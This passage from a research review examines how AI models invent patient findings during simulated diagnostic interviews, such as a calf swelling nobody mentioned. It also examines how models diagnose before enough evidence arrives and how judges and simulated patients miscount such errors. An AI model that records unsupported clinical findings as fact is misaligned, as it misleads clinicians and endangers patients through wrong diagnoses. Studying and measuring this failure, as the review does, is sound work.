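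That conclusion fits the weakest models better than the strongest. GPT-6 Luna regained only 8.9 of its 36.5 points. GLM may have missed other findings GPT-6 Luna needed, or GPT-6 Luna may reason less well from a long conversation than from a complete case. The complete case also includes late tests, such as biopsies, that can settle a diagnosis almost by themselves.

The test also does not separate the effect of missing findings from that of fabricated ones. The researchers passed on only the visible conversation, so anything a weaker model had invented in its own interview was removed along with its questions. Some of Llama's improvement could therefore come from losing false findings. GLM's written readings of the images stayed in the conversation, so any mistakes in them would have reached every model.

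### Failures with other causes

In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 1,387 cases. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower after an interview than from a written record of the same case. They then labelled 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed, allowing more than one label for each.

In 40% of the failures, the model hedged or fell back on general advice about further tests, even when it had already collected enough evidence. In 30%, it never asked the few questions the reviewers considered decisive. It named a broad syndrome instead of a specific disease in 13%, and gave no usable diagnosis in 9%.

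The scheme has no label for fabricated findings, so it can't show how many failures they caused. Since the four shares add up to 92%, at least 8% of the failures had none of these labels, and for GPT-4o at least 21% had none. Fabrication could also have caused some of the labelled failures, because a model that has invented an answer has no reason to ask the question. Hedging is harder to explain this way, because the invented calf swelling in the chest-pain example made the system more certain, whereas a model that hedges isn't certain enough. Many of these failures would probably remain even if models stopped inventing findings.

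The interview format allows higher accuracy than the models reached. On 60 difficult cases with the same simulated patient, three resident physicians averaged 48% correct in about seven turns, while five models averaged 27% in about twelve.

### Misleading evidence in a fixed sequence

To isolate the effect of false information, researchers have to keep the rest of the case the same. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with MedEVM, a benchmark of 1,050 published cases. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and receives one finding per turn, with an average of 25.6 findings per case. After each finding, it either waits or gives a diagnosis it can't change. It can't ask questions, so its interpretation of the findings doesn't affect which one comes next.

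Each case has a sufficiency boundary, the earliest turn at which the findings rule out every diagnosis except the correct one. If $C(t)$ is the set of diagnoses still compatible with the findings up to turn $t$, and $y^*$ is the correct diagnosis, the boundary is

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : C(t) = \{y^*\} \,\}.$$

The average boundary is at turn 21.3, so most cases remain unresolved until late. The researchers kept only cases for which three language models agreed on the exact turn. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases, and a majority accepted the annotation in 94% of them. The students' own estimates of the boundary typically varied by a little under one turn.

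For 318 of the cases, the researchers wrote a weak and a strong piece of misleading evidence, both favouring the same wrong diagnosis. In one case, the patient had a ball of fungus in the middle ear, and the strong version added an eardrum test that suggested ordinary fluid behind the eardrum. A later tissue sample showed the fungus, so the true findings still identified the correct diagnosis.

The next table gives results for five of the nine models when the misleading evidence came early in the sequence. Each number is the difference between the strong and weak versions, in percentage points. "Belief" is the probability the model assigned to the wrong diagnosis, which the researchers measured in a copy of the conversation.

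| Strong version minus weak version | Belief, immediately | Belief, after all the evidence | Wrong diagnosis given | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.6 | 8.6 | 35.0 | 26.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 31.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 | 10.8 | 24.0 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.2 | 7.7 | 29.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The strong version reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. Neither comparison uses the unaltered case, so these figures leave out any harm from the weak version, which may be considerable. In a related test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the planted diagnosis in 66.4% of the strong-version cases before the corrective evidence arrived. This is more than twice the 29.6-point difference in the table, so the weak version probably misled the model often too, unless it would have chosen that diagnosis anyway.

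The effect also persisted after the true findings had ruled out the wrong diagnosis. Once every finding had arrived, belief in that diagnosis was still 4.4 to 12.5 points higher with the strong version. The researchers also inserted the false evidence just after the boundary, when the case was already settled. There, the strong version caused a drop of 3.9 to 17.9 points in how often the models ranked the correct diagnosis first.

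Later evidence reversed much of the added belief in the wrong diagnosis. For Qwen3.6-27B, this added belief fell from 24.6 points to 8.6, but accuracy was still 26.7 points lower with false findings than without them. This is probably because the model often gave its diagnosis before later evidence had corrected the error.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by only one point, but it was already low. On the unaltered cases, the model gave its diagnosis before the boundary 99.1% of the time, and only 10.9% of its answers were right.

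### Answering before the evidence is in

Answering early reduced accuracy even when every finding was true. Across the nine models, the share of all unaltered cases diagnosed before the boundary ranged from 15.8% for Kimi-K2.5 to 99.1% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also tested seven models in thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before acting. All seven answered early more often than without it, in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and its share of correct answers fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

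Without thinking mode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models gave no diagnosis in 30.9% to 37.4% of cases, so a general instruction to wait longer before diagnosing could make them worse.

Feng and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose by answering too early, using a method they call an oracle intervention. They reran the cases in which a model had answered too soon, changed every diagnosis before the boundary to a decision to wait, and then let the model act freely. Accuracy on those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Between 32.9% and 50.5% of the cases changed from wrong to right, and 1.9% to 6.2% changed from right to wrong.

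The gain over all 1,050 cases depends on how often a model answers early. It was 44.9 points for Qwen3-8B but only 5.3 for each of the Kimi models. A working system wouldn't know where the boundary is, so it couldn't apply this delay directly. The cases contained no planted falsehoods, so the gain measures only the effect of premature closure.

When the researchers shuffled the findings before the boundary, 29.0% to 52.9% of the outcomes changed. If both versions of a case reached the boundary, the models' beliefs there were nearly the same, and only 3.6% to 20.6% of the outcomes differed. Much of the effect of order therefore seems to come from changing when a model stops, which would make a false finding near the start of an interview especially dangerous.

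This instability also makes it hard to judge the effect of a false finding from a single case. Merely reassigning the letters that labelled the ten diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. An experimenter who ran one interview with an invented finding and one without could easily mistake such variation for harm from the finding.

Some findings are more likely than others to make a model stop gathering information and give a diagnosis. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce MINT, 1,035 exam cases split into successive turns. They describe laboratory results as "strong lures", although the results are true. In ten-turn cases, they told GPT-5-mini to wait until it had enough information, and varied only the position of the laboratory results. When the results came at turn two, the model gave its first answer in that turn in 75.0% of cases,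 compared with 13.9% when they came at turn five and 8.3% at turn ten. The later figures are low partly because the model had often answered already.

An invented laboratory result could therefore do harm both by favouring the wrong disease and by prompting the model to stop asking questions. This is an inference, because MINT doesn't test false results.

MINT also allows a model to change its answer, which MedEVM does not. On the largest set of exam questions, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time and its last answer 94.8%, close to the 95.5% it scored with the full case. Among the commercial models, changes from wrong to right were up to 10.6 times as common as the reverse. An early diagnosis does much less damage if the model can revise it and keeps receiving true findings. MINT provides those findings on a schedule, but in an interview the model has to ask for them.

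Long interviews aren't necessarily safer. In most of the models that Ravenda and colleagues tested, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones and included about one more test. Difficult cases probably take longer and produce more errors.

### When the diagnosis survives a false finding

A simple inequality shows when a false finding changes the diagnosis. Let $O$ be the odds of the correct diagnosis against a rival, based only on the true findings. Let $\lambda$ be the number of times more common the false finding is in the rival disease than in the correct one. If the findings are independent within each disease, recording the false finding changes the odds to $O/\lambda$. The correct diagnosis stays ahead of the rival as long as

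$$O > \lambda .$$

In the chest-pain example, calf swelling is eight times as common in embolism as in pneumonia, so $\lambda$ is 8. After the opening message, pneumonia is twice as likely as embolism, so $O$ is 2. Because $O$ is less than $\lambda$, the invented swelling puts embolism first. A truthful report of fever multiplies $O$ by 0.80/0.15, raising it to 10.7. Pneumonia then leads with 55%, against 41% for embolism, even though the calf swelling is still on the record. A truthful "no" about recent immobility raises $O$ to 32, which makes pneumonia four times as likely as embolism.

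So the same false finding can cause a wrong diagnosis in a system that stops after the opening message and do no visible harm in one that asks about fever. False findings and early answers make each other worse because a system that answers early has less true evidence to outweigh a false finding.

A false finding can also be harmless because it is equally common in all the leading candidates, or because it favours the correct diagnosis. If the patient really had an embolism, the invented swelling would help the system reach the right answer, and a test of accuracy would count the case as a success. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions written by language models, gives a report no points for factual accuracy if a fabricated fact affects the diagnosis, and at most one point for any reasoning that depends on that fact. The rule makes no exception for correct diagnoses.

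### Patients who invent and patients who withhold

False findings also reduce final accuracy in live interviews, where a model can ask more questions. MedDialBench, the benchmark with scripted patients, measures both this loss and the loss from missing information. Luo and colleagues had five models interview patients in 85 cases. Each patient cooperated in one interview, concealed true symptoms in another, and invented symptoms in a third.

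| Correct diagnoses (%) | Patient cooperates | Patient withholds | Patient invents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 74.1 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 68.2 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 63.5 | 49.4 |
| Average | 78.8 | 68.9 | 56.5 |

Invented symptoms lowered final accuracy by 22.4 points on average, and withheld symptoms lowered it by 9.9. The drop from invented symptoms was 1.7 to 3.4 times as large as the drop from withheld ones, depending on the model. Inventing symptoms was the only one of ten difficult behaviours that had a statistically significant effect on every model.

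The models still collected most of the true facts from patients who invented symptoms. The share of key facts they collected fell by only 0.06 on average, less than with patients who withheld information. The invented symptoms must therefore have lowered accuracy mainly by misleading the models, and less by causing them to miss facts.

The comparison depends on the scripts, though, because there is no common measure of how much a patient invents and how much a patient withholds. The example script for inventing symptoms is designed to suggest a particular rival disease. A patient who conceals the one decisive symptom could reduce accuracy more than a patient who invents a vague one. Denying a real symptom also gives the model false information, but it lowered accuracy by only 10.3 points.

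Luo and colleagues also combined the behaviours. If invention and withholding acted independently, each would remove the same proportion of correct diagnoses whether or not the other was present. The expected accuracy would then be

$$78.8 \times \frac{56.5}{78.8} \times \frac{68.9}{78.8} \approx 49.4\% .$$

The actual figure was 40.2%. This fits the inequality above, because the model has less true evidence to outweigh the invented findings when a patient withholds symptoms.

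Incoherent speech did no harm by itself. Average accuracy was 81.2%, and these patients revealed slightly more of the key facts. But when the patient was incoherent and also invented symptoms, accuracy fell to 40.9%, well below the 56.5% for invented symptoms alone. The reason is less clear, but a jumbled account may make it harder to notice that some symptoms don't fit.

The accuracy figures give little support to the researchers' conclusion that thorough questioning helps against withheld information but not against invented symptoms. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek asked the most questions, taking 17 or 18 turns with cooperative patients, while Claude and Gemini took 9 to 11. When patients withheld information, the two thorough models lost an average of 10 points of accuracy and the two quick ones lost 12. When patients invented symptoms, the losses were 19 and 26 points, so the thorough models had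 a larger advantage. Four models are too few to settle this, and Gemini had more accuracy to lose because it started with the highest. The inequality still suggests that extra true findings should help against false ones.

### What a model's own errors cost

In all these experiments, the false finding came from outside the model. The closest test of how a model's own errors affect its final accuracy is ClinHallu, the image benchmark in which Yang and colleagues replaced each model's description of an image with a reference version. Their results also show how often a model answers correctly despite a faulty description.

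On VQA-RAD, the radiology set, an average of 42.9% of the descriptions contained hallucinated content, and the 11 models answered 28.1% of the questions wrongly. Even if every wrong answer followed a faulty description, another 14.8% of the questions had a faulty description but a correct answer. At least a third of the faulty descriptions therefore did not lead to a wrong answer. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the same calculation gives more than half.

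Correcting the descriptions raised accuracy on this set by 15.5 points. Dividing that gain by the 42.9% of descriptions that were faulty gives 0.36, or roughly one correct answer lost for every three faulty descriptions. On the other three sets, the ratio is between 0.23 and 0.28, or about one in four.

These ratios are rough. They may be too high, because correcting a description also repairs omissions. They may also be too low, because the judge compared each description with a single reference written by another model and may have marked some acceptable descriptions as faulty. In that case, each real error would reduce accuracy by more than the ratio suggests. However, the judge's labels for descriptions agreed with those of two human evaluators about 92% of the time.

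Yang and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to hallucinate less, but the results don't give a firmer estimate of how much false findings reduce accuracy. On VQA-RAD, training on full reasoning led to 5.6 points fewer faulty descriptions than training on answers alone, but only 0.9 points more accuracy. On PathVQA, the pathology set, the reduction in faulty descriptions and the gain in accuracy were both 5.2 points. The training also reduced errors of medical knowledge, which may explain part of the accuracy gain.

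### Why planted evidence is an imperfect guide

The share of correct diagnoses that spontaneous fabrication turns into wrong ones is roughly

$$s \times w \times k .$$

Here $s$ is the share of consultations with a fabricated finding, $w$ is the share of those in which the finding favours a wrong diagnosis, and $k$ is the chance that such a finding then changes the outcome. Experiments with planted evidence set $s$ and $w$ at or near 1, so they mainly measure $k$. In MedDialBench, average accuracy fell from 78.8% to 56.5%, a net loss of 28% of the correct diagnoses. If half of all consultations contained a fabricated finding, 30% of those findings favoured a wrong diagnosis, and $k$ were still 0.28, fabrication would reduce the number of correct diagnoses by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.28, or about 4%.

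The first two numbers in that calculation are invented, and none of these studies measures $w$, which is probably well below 1. Models tend to add findings that usually accompany a disease already suspected. Such a finding supports the correct diagnosis if the suspicion is right, but makes the mistake harder to correct if it is wrong. Planted evidence overstates the harm in this respect, because it always points towards a diagnosis that the researchers chose for being wrong.

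$k$ could be higher when a model fabricates the findings itself. MedEVM supplies the remaining true findings regardless of the model's current diagnosis, but in an interview, a system that has falsely recorded a swollen calf may never ask about fever, so the odds in favour of pneumonia may never recover. MedEVM also adds only one misleading finding per case, while OpenManus averaged 3.4 fabrications per case in its simulated consultations. Two independent false findings, each eight times as common in embolism as in pneumonia, would together shift the odds by a factor of 64, enough to outweigh the odds of 32 in favour of pneumonia after two truthful answers.

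Findings invented by the model are easier to expose than those invented by the patient. If the model invents a swollen calf and then asks about it, a patient with a normal calf will say it isn't swollen, whereas a patient who has made up slurred speech will probably confirm it if asked again.

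## How fabrication is measured, and how far the measurements can be trusted

Estimates of how often models fabricate findings depend on what the evaluator treats as one claim, which facts they compare it with, and who or what makes the comparison.

### Counting claims turn by turn

Evaluators save everything the patient and the model write at each turn, including any notes the model keeps for itself, and log when each fact about the patient becomes available. They split the model's output into single claims and classify each as supported or unsupported by the facts available at that turn. They then check whether the unsupported claims reappear in later turns or in the evidence for the final diagnosis.

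Splitting matters because a sentence can be partly right. "She has a cough and a swollen calf" may combine something the patient said with something she didn't. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) had a model break written reasoning into statements of one fact each, replacing pronouns and preserving negations. If the model drops the negation in "no fever", the resulting statement reports a fever that nobody asserted. *FactEHR* (2024) describes a way to check this step for clinical notes, by testing whether each extracted fact follows from the note and whether the note's content follows from the extracted facts.

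Suppose the patient in the chest-pain case again opens with sharp pain on breathing in and breathlessness. The model lists both in its notes, adds calf swelling, and writes that clots in the lung often start in the leg. It then asks about recent immobility. She says she has been on her feet all week and mentions a cough. In its second set of notes, the model lists the cough, the lack of immobility, the calf swelling again, and a fever she hasn't mentioned. It then asks whether she is coughing anything up. She describes green phlegm and adds that she has had a fever since last night. The model diagnoses pneumonia from her fever, cough, phlegm and breathlessness, but also recommends a scan for clots because of the swollen calf.

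| Finding in the model's output | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 (final answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pain on breathing in | supported | | |
| Breathlessness | supported | | supported |
| Calf swelling | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Cough | | supported | supported |
| No recent immobility | | supported | |
| Fever | | unsupported | supported |
| Green phlegm | | | supported |

The table leaves out the remark about clots, which is general medical knowledge.

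The model made 12 statements about the patient, and four of them (33%) were unsupported. The statements contained seven different findings, two of which (29%) were unsupported when they first appeared. One of the two, the calf swelling, remained unsupported, and the model reused it as a reason to recommend the scan. One of the five findings in the final answer (20%) was unsupported. An evaluator who counts affected consultations would report 100%, because the only consultation was affected.

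These figures are all correct, but they don't all have the same denominator, so a fabrication rate means little unless its denominator is stated. For example, the 97.2% for OpenManus is a share of cases, whereas MedBench v5 reports shares of claims.

### What timing and final answers hide

If the evaluator checked the same output against the finished transcript, the early fever would count as supported because the patient eventually reported one, and the number of unsupported statements would fall from four to three. Checking against the hidden case record could lower the count to zero if the record mentioned a swollen calf that the patient never brought up, although the model had no grounds for either finding when it wrote them down. Correct guesses can still do harm, because the model has less reason to ask about a finding it has already recorded.

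A score for the final answer would miss both fabrications, since pneumonia is the right diagnosis. Jang and colleagues also found that more accurate answers can accompany more hallucinated reasoning. They scored the answers and reasoning of four models on three clinical tasks. On MedExpQA, a set of medical exam questions, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash answered more accurately than GPT-5.4-mini, but an average of 20.3% of the claims in its reasoning were hallucinated, compared with 15.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures include wrong medical knowledge as well as false statements about the case.

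Accuracy was a fair guide to hallucination across the four models, which differed widely. More accurate models hallucinated less on every task, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.97. The researchers also ran each model in four arrangements, once alone and three times as a group of copies that discussed the case. Within a single model, the correlation between accuracy and hallucination ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. Each of these within-model correlations is based on only four points, so the individual values are unreliable. Still, the results give developers no reason to assume that improving a system's accuracy also reduces its fabrications.

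### Where evaluators draw the line

A judge that accepts only what the transcript states word for word will count legitimate inferences as fabrications. *Beyond Literal Summarization* measures this effect in model-written notes from 100 consultations. A judge with strict instructions flagged 35.2% of claims, while human reviewers flagged 10.4%. With instructions that allowed paraphrase and reasonable inference, and access to a database of medical terms, the judge flagged 9.1%.

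The two averages are close, but the judge and the reviewers may have flagged different claims. The new instructions also allow standard summary phrases, such as "in no acute distress", if the patient's vital signs are normal. That is reasonable in a note about a patient a doctor has examined, but in a text chat nobody has seen the patient, so the phrase would be an invented negative finding. A judge for diagnostic interviews should therefore be much stricter about inferring one finding from another.

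Evaluators also have to decide how to count claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. When Jang and colleagues compared reasoning with hospital records, they labelled claims as supported, contradicted or not in context, but reported only the contradictions. If a record doesn't mention the patient's calves, an invented finding of calf swelling is labelled "not in context" and left out of the results. Their rates for these tasks are therefore a poor measure of fabricated findings, which often fill a gap in the record without contradicting anything in it.

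### How often judges are wrong

Human reviewers are the usual standard for testing a model judge, but they also disagree with each other. In *VeriFact* (2025), three clinicians compared each claim about a patient with the patient's health record. For text written by a language model, they agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of whole sentences, which supports splitting the output into single claims before checking it. But among claims that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported or not addressed by the record, agreement was only 30.8% to 50.7%. Selecting claims by these rare labels makes agreement look worse than it is overall, but a count of fabrications depends on the same labels.

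Model judges add errors of their own. Ding and colleagues compared MedBench v5's automatic scores with human ratings for 440 answers. The three human raters were fairly consistent with each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.74. The automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ratings and a weighted kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This check is weak evidence for or against the benchmark's hallucination results, because the raters compared general medical answers with reference answers and did not review the labels for unsupported claims. Many of the automatic scores also combine a judge's opinion with a recall measure, so some of the disagreement may not come from the judge. The persistence and reuse ratios therefore depend on a judge whose accuracy at identifying unsupported claims is unknown.

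A more direct test suggests that AI judges can miss most hallucinations. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, collected 4,418 replies from mental-health chatbots. Three people from different groups, including clinicians, patients and caregivers, labeled each reply, and a senior expert decided when they weren't unanimous. Only 87 replies contained a hallucination. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, found 9.3% of the hallucinations here and 1.6% in a public dataset. GPT-5 found 15.4%, and about 85% of the replies it flagged were false alarms.

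This failure would not have been apparent from accuracy. GPT-5 judged 93.6% of replies correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 98.0% of the full collection.

These results may not carry over to diagnostic interviews. The replies are single answers to mental health questions, and the researchers' example of a hallucination is an invented drug, which is false medical knowledge. The judges also had no case record, and checking a claim against a short list of released facts is probably easier. The human annotations used as the standard are uncertain too. Hussain and colleagues tested individual annotators using F1, which combines the share of real errors an annotator finds with the share of their flags that are correct. The average was 0.536, even after the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.2.

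Their own detector asks a language model narrower questions, such as whether a named drug or person seems made up, and trains a conventional classifier on the answers. It reached an F1 of 0.717, compared with 0.661 for a classifier that used no language model, only surface features such as length, punctuation and hedging words. Much of the detector's success could therefore come from the style of the replies, which would be little help in spotting a fabricated but plausible finding such as calf swelling.

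LLM judges have done much better on narrow questions. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a GPT-5.4-mini judge agreed with trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 checklist items. Agreement on items about hallucination and safety was 96.4% in English and 95.2% in Chinese. The test covered the output of only one model, and raw agreement can be high because most items have the same answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many of them, though agreement varied widely between tasks. It also lists known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for the output of models related to the judge.

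A model judge can agree closely with physicians on a study's main outcome and still miss a rare one. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three model judges decided whether chatbots had given in to patients' demands for inappropriate care. The panel agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on this, with kappas of 0.957 and 0.936. But one physician classified 5.3% of the 95 conversations, and the other 10.5%, as avoiding the issue, a label the panel never used. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion, and this is necessary for fabricated findings because they are rare too.

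### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its totals. Let $u$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $c$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. The share it flags altogether is

$$m = c\,u + f\,(1-u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{m-f}{c-f}.$$

When most claims are supported, a small change in a judge's false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimated rate of unsupported claims. Suppose a judge flags 10% of all claims and catches 60% of the unsupported ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of the supported claims, the true rate of unsupported claims is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 9.1%. If it wrongly flags 9% of them, the true rate is (0.10 − 0.09)/(0.60 − 0.09), or 2.0%. Missed errors lower the reported rate. If the true rate were 10%, a judge that caught only 9.3%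 of unsupported claims and raised no false alarms would report a rate below 1%.

Researchers estimate $c$ and $f$ from a calibration set, a sample that both humans and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction of this type, with confidence intervals that cover the uncertainty in both the calibration set and the test results. The judge's error rates may also differ between the models being tested. If two models fabricate equally often, but the judge detects 80% of one model's fabrications and 40% of the other's, the second will appear to fabricate half as often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using one calibration for several models without justification.

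### Ratios built on a handful of events

A ratio based on one or two events is unstable, even with a perfect judge. MedBench v5's suppression ratio covers only claims that a contradiction exposes. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the agent tasks, the ratio was 1.00 at baseline, 0.00 when the researchers delayed evidence, and 1.00 again when they also inserted a contradiction. The model's behaviour is unlikely to have reversed twice. If a contradiction exposes only one unsupported claim, the ratio can only be 0 or 1.

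Many other entries for this measure are 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 or 0.75, the values that two, three or four events would produce, but the tables don't give the number of events. If a model corrects one of two exposed claims, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 1% to 99%. If it corrects four of four, the interval runs from 40% to 100%. The fall in Gemini 3.1 Pro's suppression ratio on the text cases may therefore be mostly noise.

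Ding and colleagues calculate each ratio within a conversation and then average across conversations, which can add to the problem. Suppose one conversation contains a single unsupported claim, which reappears, and another contains ten, none of which reappear. The average of the two ratios is 50%, although only one of the 11 claims (9%) persisted.

Jang and colleagues had more data, with 200 items for each combination of model, task and arrangement. They estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a result on thousands of random resamples of the items. Still, only 12 of their 36 comparisons between a group of copies and the same model alone had a 95% interval that excluded zero. About two would do so by chance if no real differences existed. Each combination ran only once, so the intervals also leave out variation between runs. MedBench v5 used between 15 and 50 cases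 per condition, so small differences between its models deserve little weight.

### Simulated patients that invent facts

Most of these experiments use a language model as the patient, and it can fabricate findings too. For example, if the doctor model asks about the calves and the case record doesn't mention them, the simulated patient might reply that one is a bit swollen. An evaluator who checks the doctor model's notes only against the record will blame the doctor model for the swelling, while one who checks them only against the transcript will find no error, even though the false answer may still lead to a wrong diagnosis. To assign the error correctly, an evaluator has to compare the doctor model's claims with the transcript and the patient's answers with the record.

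Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such errors in *MedDialogRubrics*, a benchmark of 5,200 synthetic cases. They divided each case into atomic facts, such as a headache, its two-week duration and its trigger, and instructed the simulated patient to answer from that list. The system also compares each draft answer with the list. If the two conflict, it withholds the answer and gives the patient model a correction prompt, such as a reminder that the record describes a non-smoker. The prompt stays in the conversation so that the error doesn't return.

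The patient's hallucination rate was 12.9% with an ordinary prompt. The list of facts reduced it to 7.6%, and the correction prompts reduced it further to 4.9%. The results table doesn't give a denominator for these rates. If 4.9% is the chance of an error in each answer and the errors are independent, about 45% of 12-turn interviews would still contain at least one error.

The correction works only for answers that conflict with the list. When the doctor model asks about something missing from the record, Gong and colleagues tell the simulated patient to give a plausible answer that doesn't contradict the record. An invented "yes" about a swollen calf could satisfy that rule. Long and colleagues have theirs express uncertainty instead, and base each answer on at most two facts. The patient in *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) gives an "uncertain, unavailable, or negative response", though a negative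 response may be false.

Audits of other simulators report low error rates, though they count different things:

- In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three annotators checked 265 answers, and 0.75% of them, or two answers, contradicted the patient's profile. This simulator looks up labelled fields and replies that it doesn't know if a field is missing.
- For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 interviews based on real general-practice records and found the patients' answers highly consistent with them, including for patients who were meant to be vague or confused.
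- *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) reports on 8,210 medical details that simulated patients mentioned. A model judge labelled 1.1% as inaccurate and 2.3% as unsupported.

The last audit suggests that looking only for contradictions could miss about two thirds of a simulated patient's errors. *MentalHospital* (2026) uses a more suitable definition, which counts any symptom, history, experience or causal explanation that the record doesn't support.

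However, the judge that produced the 8,210 labels agreed poorly with humans on 292 details that the researchers had deliberately altered (kappa 0.24). Across the whole sample, it agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all items belong in one category, as the altered details do, so 0.24 may make the judge look worse than it is.

A benchmark is also less independent if one model has several roles. Gong and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 both to play the patient and to score the doctor models' questions. For their wider tests of judging, they formed a panel by adding GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also among the doctor models under test. Measured against experts, the panel's majority vote had an F1 of 75% to 79% for deciding whether a doctor model had asked the necessary questions. This F1 doesn't measure how well the panel would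 detect fabricated findings.

### Earlier tests with single answers

The first benchmarks for medical hallucination didn't involve patients. *Med-HALT* (2023) tests reasoning and memory. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the reasoning part includes multiple-choice questions with no correct option and questions that make no sense, which a model should recognise. The memory part asks for the title or web link of an article in PubMed, a database of medical research, so a model that invents a link has not fabricated a finding about a patient.

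*MedHallu* (2025) contains 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a generated false one, and tests whether a model can tell them apart. Models had the most trouble with false answers that were close to the truth. When models could also reply "not sure", a larger share of the answers they flagged as false were in fact false. The test is still used, for instance in the *Medmarks* (2026) suite.

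*MedFabric* (2026) identifies two reasons why scores on such tests may be too high. The correct answers come from people and the false ones from language models, so a detector can succeed by recognising the writing style. Some tests also give the detector the exact passage that settles the question, which it would have to find in practice. The second criticism applies less to a diagnostic interview, where the evaluator already has the transcript. The larger limitation for interviews is that a test of single answers doesn't release facts in sequence, so it can't measure whether a claim came too early, persisted or changed the next question.

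### What a sound study would report

A study of fabrication in diagnostic interviews should report the number of fabricated findings alongside the number of statements, distinct findings and consultations, and count errors of medical knowledge separately. It should publish the log of when each fact became available, so that other researchers can repeat the comparison. It should also report the simulated patient's errors on questions the record doesn't answer, and show whether the results change when the affected interviews are excluded.

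*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that studies using a model judge state whether the results are raw or corrected, how large the calibration set was, how often the judge erred, and which sources of randomness the confidence intervals cover. The calibration set has to be larger than most described here. Researchers need roughly 96 confirmed fabrications to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share of fabrications that a judge catches. If 10% of claims are unsupported, human reviewers would have to label about 960 claims to find that many, and if 2% are, about 4,800. Reviewing only the claims the judge flagged would take much less work, but it would not show how many fabrications the judge missed.

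## Controls on questioning and on when a diagnosis is given

A model that diagnoses early has little true evidence to outweigh a false finding. Developers have tried to keep models from diagnosing too early by making them ask more questions, wait for more findings or pass a check before they answer. Most of these controls target missing information. They deal with a fabricated finding only if some step compares the record with what the patient said.

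### Letting a model decline to answer

Li and colleagues tried the simplest control in 2024 with MEDIQ, a set of exam questions they had turned into interviews. They told models to either question the simulated patient or answer the exam question at each turn. Accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when the same models had to answer immediately from the same opening information. In most cases, the models asked no questions.

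When GPT-3.5 asked questions, it often asked about things the patient's record didn't cover, and then repeated them. Deleting the unanswerable exchanges raised its accuracy by two percentage points, and so did deleting the repetitions. When the researchers deleted the repetitions and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, making it 2.3 points higher than when the model answered immediately. The interviews had produced useful facts, but the model had trouble using them in a cluttered dialogue.

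Li and colleagues' full system, MEDIQ-Expert, divides the work into five steps:

1. The model writes an initial assessment of the case and notes what is missing.
2. It rates its confidence that it can answer. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the system goes straight to step 5.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a question about a single fact.
4. The system adds the question and the patient's reply to the conversation log and returns to step 2.
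5. The model chooses an answer.

Most of the experiments concerned step 2, where the model can abstain from answering. The researchers asked the model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, as a yes or no, or on a five-point scale. The format alone made little difference. Accuracy improved consistently when the model first wrote out its reasons. Averaging several ratings lowered accuracy unless the model also gave reasons. The best version used the five-point scale, written reasons and three ratings.

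The reasons also led to better questions. In one example, the model wrote that the patient had listed her medications but hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease. It rated its confidence as "somewhat unconfident" and generated questions about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

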